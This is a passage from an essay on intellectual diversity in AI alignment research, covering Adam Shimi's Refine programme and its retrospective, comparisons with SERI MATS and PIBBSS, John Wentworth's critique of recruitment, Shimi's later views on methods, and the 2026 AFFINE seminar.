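The same holds for a model that Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published in 2009, in which scientists explore a landscape where height stands for the importance of what an approach would reveal. "Followers" prefer ground that others have already explored, and "mavericks" avoid it. Mavericks did better, and adding a few to a group of followers helped the group. In 2015 J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied that the case for dividing the work rested on errors, and that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. Even without the errors,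 the model would be of limited use to Shimi, because its mavericks choose different places to look but see the same things there as anyone else would.

Alignment researchers have no shared measure of progress. Christiano's group could reject a proposal if they found one plausible story of how it would fail, while Wentworth wanted a definition that would hold up under optimization. A result that counts as progress for one of them may not count for the other. The chemists had an advantage here, because any system of formulas had to fit the same weighings.

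Combined findings might also show that the problem has no solution. Another commenter on Shimi's post objected that the field seemed to assume alignment was solvable, and named several impossibility results, including Gödel's proof that no consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about it. The commenter argued that a community that wants a balanced portfolio needs at least a few oddballs who try to prove that its problem is unsolvable. This argument took Shimi's own reasoning a step further than his post did. The commenter later reported that Shimi was very much open to the idea and had sent a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

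## How Refine tested the idea, and later disputes over recruitment

Refine's first participants had already arrived when Shimi wrote about shapes of mind. *Shapes of Mind and Pluralism in Alignment* uses the idea to compare Refine with two other programmes, SERI MATS and PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence).

### Three ways to choose newcomers

Suppose a linguist who studies how word meanings change had applied to SERI MATS, PIBBSS and Refine. SERI MATS mainly wanted people who thought like its mentors, so its organisers would have looked for a mentor with a similar approach, and might not have found one. PIBBSS would have asked whether established alignment researchers could see a use for the linguist's ideas. Refine sought people unlike those researchers, so it could have accepted the linguist before anyone knew how the ideas might be useful.

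In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi had called the SERI MATS model an "accelerated PhD" that risked leading newcomers to adopt their mentors' assumptions. PIBBSS brought in more outside knowledge but did not necessarily aim to turn its fellows into alignment researchers. Shimi thought those fellows would be a good group to recruit from for later rounds of Refine.

Some copies of the August post merge two readers' comments into the text, making them look like Shimi's own words. One reader asked whether any shapes of mind had little to offer alignment. The other, who compared the field to investors, noted that such programmes have an incentive not to discourage even weak candidates.

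### Refine's three months

Shimi announced Refine in April 2022 with a story about a juggler whose tricks nobody else could do. The juggler had taken one move each from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punching machine, and advised looking anywhere except at other jugglers. Shimi wanted applicants with that sort of curiosity, but he ranked resourcefulness above it and knowledge of alignment last. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the first round. Participants received travel, housing and a stipend of about $3,000 a month, according to the announcement.

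Shimi was the only mentor. He thought a generalist could see the good and bad points of almost any approach, and so could give useful feedback without steering people towards a favourite. This arrangement also saved the time of established conceptual researchers, who were scarce.

The programme began with two weeks of reading and debate, one on the history and philosophy of science and one on the epistemology of alignment. Participants then had ten weeks to produce ideas. Each time a participant brought an idea, they discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw no way to improve it, the participant wrote it up and started on something else. Otherwise, the participant worked on the questions the discussion had raised. According to *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, participants at that stage were mostly generating ideas, and would work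 in October on making them understandable to others.

Shimi worried that constant judgement would wear the participants down, so he decided to evaluate people during selection and after the programme, but concentrate on helping them while it ran.

The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had close contact with the alignment field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

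### None out of five

In a retrospective that Conjecture published on 24 November, Shimi measured the programme against the goal of creating researchers with "their own radically different agendas". None of the five participants met it. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (recruiting and supporting researchers), and the fifth felt they needed more training before working directly on alignment.

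The goal had become stricter since April, when the announcement required only that each participant finish with a research idea promising enough to deserve about six more months of funding. Two of the five may have met that earlier standard.

Shimi was happy with much of the rest. Participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many researchers and become more productive. In an exit survey, all five said that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. He gave this praise extra weight because he thought people in the field were generally negative. This is reasonable, but readers can't check it without seeing the comments. In a footnote, he added that some participants had already been working on alignment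 when they arrived, and that researchers had also given negative feedback.

Before the programme began, Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth all promised to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Their judgements would have helped, but the retrospective attributes no opinion to any of them, and they do not seem to have published their evaluations. The zero and most of the successes are therefore Shimi's own assessments.

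Shimi blamed the result on Refine not trying hard enough to achieve its aim. It had advertised on websites and chat groups used by rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). Interest in alignment was already common in both groups, and the applicants were alike in many ways. Shimi wrote that Refine was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist this way. PIBBSS had assembled a more varied group, but it too had trouble reaching social scientists.

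The selection of participants was another weakness. Shimi thought independent researchers had to want to start conceptual work immediately, tolerate the emotional and financial strain, generate their own ideas, and make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these points, but each needed to improve on at least one.

He also regretted how he had run the sessions, which were mostly feedback and discussions of two of his own pieces on why alignment is hard. Next time, he would set more exercises, have participants attack existing models of alignment early on, and give them a quick tour of current research. These changes would probably make the feedback more useful. But such a tour also teaches newcomers to see the problem as current researchers do, which Refine was supposed to avoid.

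### What the score can show

Five people is a very small sample. If each had an independent 10% chance of arriving at a radically different agenda, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Even with a 30% chance each, about one group in six would produce none. A commenter on the retrospective thought the measure harsh for a similar reason. He expected variations on existing approaches to be the most common kind of success even in a programme that did everything right, and he thought three months was clearly too short.

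Refine also had no comparison group. Another commenter asked for figures from SERI MATS or other programmes meant to produce conceptual researchers, and Shimi did not know of any.

The result is better evidence about recruitment than about pluralism. Testing pluralism would require people who think differently, and enough time to see whether they find evidence that others missed. Refine didn't assemble such a group. Its measure was also poorly suited to this purpose, because someone with an unusual shape of mind may work on a familiar agenda and would then count as a failure.

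Still, the result is bad news for anyone who wants to act on Shimi's argument. If people with unusual shapes of mind are hard to reach, the field will gain less by looking for them than the argument alone suggests. Part of the problem may be that some of them never apply. One member of the effective altruism student community argued that students without a background in mathematics or machine learning could easily think technical safety work wasn't for them. The career advice they read listed existing lines of research and didn't mention starting new ones.

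Shimi had also come to doubt that creating new researchers was the right goal, because it leaves them to find out what needs doing. That may be sensible if there are decades to spare, but he thought there might not be, and he had his own plan for tackling that question directly. This is partly a judgement about how Shimi should spend his own time, so it gives others little reason to stop creating new researchers. Shimi and his colleagues had already chosen to focus on established researchers because their team had only three people. They expected that whatever helped those researchers would later help newcomers too.

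In the comments, Shimi said that the main thing SERI MATS would not replace was Refine's attempt to reach very different people, and that PIBBSS might do this instead. He had shared some of his ideas with the SERI MATS organisers, including a reading list on the history of science, and expected them to use these in a future round.

### What the participants did next

The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page still lists some of the programme's work. In one post, Chin asks what would happen if people approached AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem. In another, Bricman proposes testing alignment proposals against a set of risk scenarios.

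Leake has defended "one-shot alignment", which may come closest to the original target. The first AI would take a single action, without acting on the world and observing the results. That action would probably be to produce another AI, designed to be extremely robust. Leake argued that a sufficiently intelligent system could design it from limited information about the world. The approach would remove one source of danger, but the first AI's builders would have to get it right without learning from its behaviour in the world. The proposal is unusual, but how much it owes to Refine is unclear.

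Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory that Wentworth later cited as a model for the field. Linsefors mentored at AFFINE, a 2026 seminar on alignment theory. Shimi had predicted in 2022 that most, if not all, of the participants would contribute to the field, and he was right about at least these two. Organising and mentoring are different from founding a new research agenda, so their later work does not change the score on the original measure, though it suggests that the measure left out much of what such a programme can achieve.

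### A portfolio of mentors

In a later exchange on the forum, a critic of Shimi's position argued that the field should put most of its effort into existing approaches. The critic wrote that leading AI companies planned to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, and that more than three or four scientifically sound approaches used together would cover almost all the complexity of human values. The critic did not show where this number came from, though the argument depends heavily on it.

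The director of MATS (then called SERI MATS) disagreed less with Shimi, and saw some chance that alignment needed radically new paradigms. He said MATS supported a "diverse portfolio" of research agendas that might prove useful in different scenarios. At the time, these included studying the internal workings of AI models, testing models for dangerous capabilities, Wentworth's theoretical work, and governance research.

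This is a good answer to anyone who thinks MATS relies entirely on one idea, but it does less to address Shimi's worry, because the variety comes from the mentors. If each newcomer adopts their mentor's view of the problem, ten newcomers under five mentors start from at most five views. A participant in the 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended, with more emphasis on diversity, than the later rounds, which focused on apprenticeship.

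MATS still pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and is now very selective. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported in 2025 that applications had grown roughly twentyfold in three years, and that the admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's. Its mentors include Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who spent over a decade in neuroscience before turning to AI safety. Newcomers who take a neuroscientist's approach to neural networks can therefore find a mentor, but those whose approach no mentor shares still have the same problem as in 2022.

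Small teams have another reason to choose people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than taking on a stranger who needed checking.

### Wentworth's case for physicists

In December 2024, Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth thought the field had been recruiting people who were not skilled enough.

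He explained this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC illustrated with a diamond vault. She correctly realises that she is making no progress, and moves to another area. Bob picks an easier problem and gets results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. As this pattern repeats, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not these are the important ones. Many newcomers also glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and switch to something easier without quite noticing.

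Wentworth proposed recruiting people who could see a way to start. He thought they needed roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc", and blamed the field's reliance on student effective altruism clubs for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates instead. He cared more about the skills than the qualification, since he had only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He also wanted the new recruits to form a mostly separate community so that they would not pick up the current field's habits.

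Shimi could accept much of Wentworth's diagnosis, since Bob's easy results resemble the safe, familiar work that Refine was meant to get people away from. But Wentworth's remedy prioritizes ability and takes its model from physics, a way of thinking that Wentworth himself had already brought to the field. This is the right policy if skill is the main obstacle, but if the evidence is as dispersed as Shimi thought, a field full of excellent physicists would still miss some of it.

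A commenter with experience of recruiting in France replied that people had more or less tried this already, and that it didn't work. The commenter had organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of making an AI accept correction, and invited mathematics olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris. The commenter said that the people who did well in the field in the long run were the motivated ones who already knew its ideas, reasoned carefully and were willing to share their work online. The commenter also cited Scott Aaronson's time at OpenAI, which they thought had produced little of use for safety.

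This is useful evidence that raw talent isn't enough, but a poor test of Wentworth's proposal. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist, and brilliant students lack the years of research that Wentworth considered essential. Another commenter made the related point that Wentworth seemed to have met physicists with research experience who wanted to work on alignment. The French groups had not found doctoral students to work on alignment, but they hadn't looked for any.

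Gietelink Oldenziel was flattered by the praise for ILIAD but did not want the conference used to attack the rest of the field. He thought theoretical work was neglected and might be crucial, but he also valued much of the mainstream research that Wentworth dismissed, and he granted that theory might arrive too late or fail. One reply accepted that both kinds of work were valuable but argued that an extra researcher would now contribute more to theory because so few people worked on it. This argument is close to Shimi's reasoning about diminishing returns.

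One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was a sensible choice of problems that people could solve. Another found his account of flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve alignment directly.

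### Shimi on methods

Six months after Wentworth's essay, Shimi linked to it in *A Methodologist's Apology* (2025), which discusses why physicists almost always fail at complex problems outside physics, including alignment. By then, Shimi was writing a newsletter about problem-solving methods in every field, from physics to cooking. He judged that alignment had made "next to no progress in ten years".

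His explanation draws on *Physics Avoidance*, a book by the philosopher Mark Wilson. Most problems are too complicated to work through directly, so successful methods take shortcuts that work only where the world has some regularity to exploit. A cook can usually guess the quantities for a stew, because small differences rarely spoil it, but may fail when guessing for pastry, where they matter. On this view, physicists are good at exploiting regularities that medicine or alignment may not have.

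Shimi remained a pluralist about methods. He agreed with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that no single, simple method accounts for the success of science, but rejected Feyerabend's conclusion that "anything goes". He hoped for a theory that would explain why each method works where it does.

This changes the emphasis of the 2022 argument. Bringing in someone who thinks differently helps only if their methods rely on a regularity that alignment has. Trying several methods makes sense while nobody knows which regularities those are. A good theory of methods would narrow the search and might favour a few kinds of researcher, but Shimi wrote that he was far from having such a theory.

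### AFFINE and the search for new frames

In 2026, thirty people attended the first AFFINE seminar, which lasted about a month. Most had a background in science or technology. The organisers wanted them to look for new frames (ways of stating the alignment problem) and to resist the pressure to produce papers.

Part of their reasoning was that AI would keep improving faster at research within an existing frame than at finding a new one, because good work within a frame is easier to reward in training. AI systems had already become very good at mathematics, coding and other work with precisely stated problems and checkable answers. The organisers also thought people struggle to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves. On this view, progress will come to depend on people who can ask the right questions.

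Nobody knows how long this imbalance will last, and AI may learn to find good frames as well. While it lasts, AI's ability to quickly work out what follows from each frame is another reason to want more of them. A researcher with an odd idea would no longer need years to discover whether it led anywhere.

Refine had tried to select people who already saw things differently, whereas AFFINE treated finding frames mainly as a skill to practise. AFFINE had mentors, but participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to mark topics they could explain to one another, and spent a lot of time at whiteboards. At first many of them tried to guess what output the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright to do ambitious theoretical work and to avoid anything they could make much progress on in a month.

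Some participants worked in governance or public communication, or planned to. The organisers first saw their presence as a flaw in a theory seminar. But these participants found the seminar more useful than events on governance, and the organisers decided to invite such people deliberately in future.

A month later, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the scores. Refine's participants had also recommended their programme highly, although Shimi scored it at zero.
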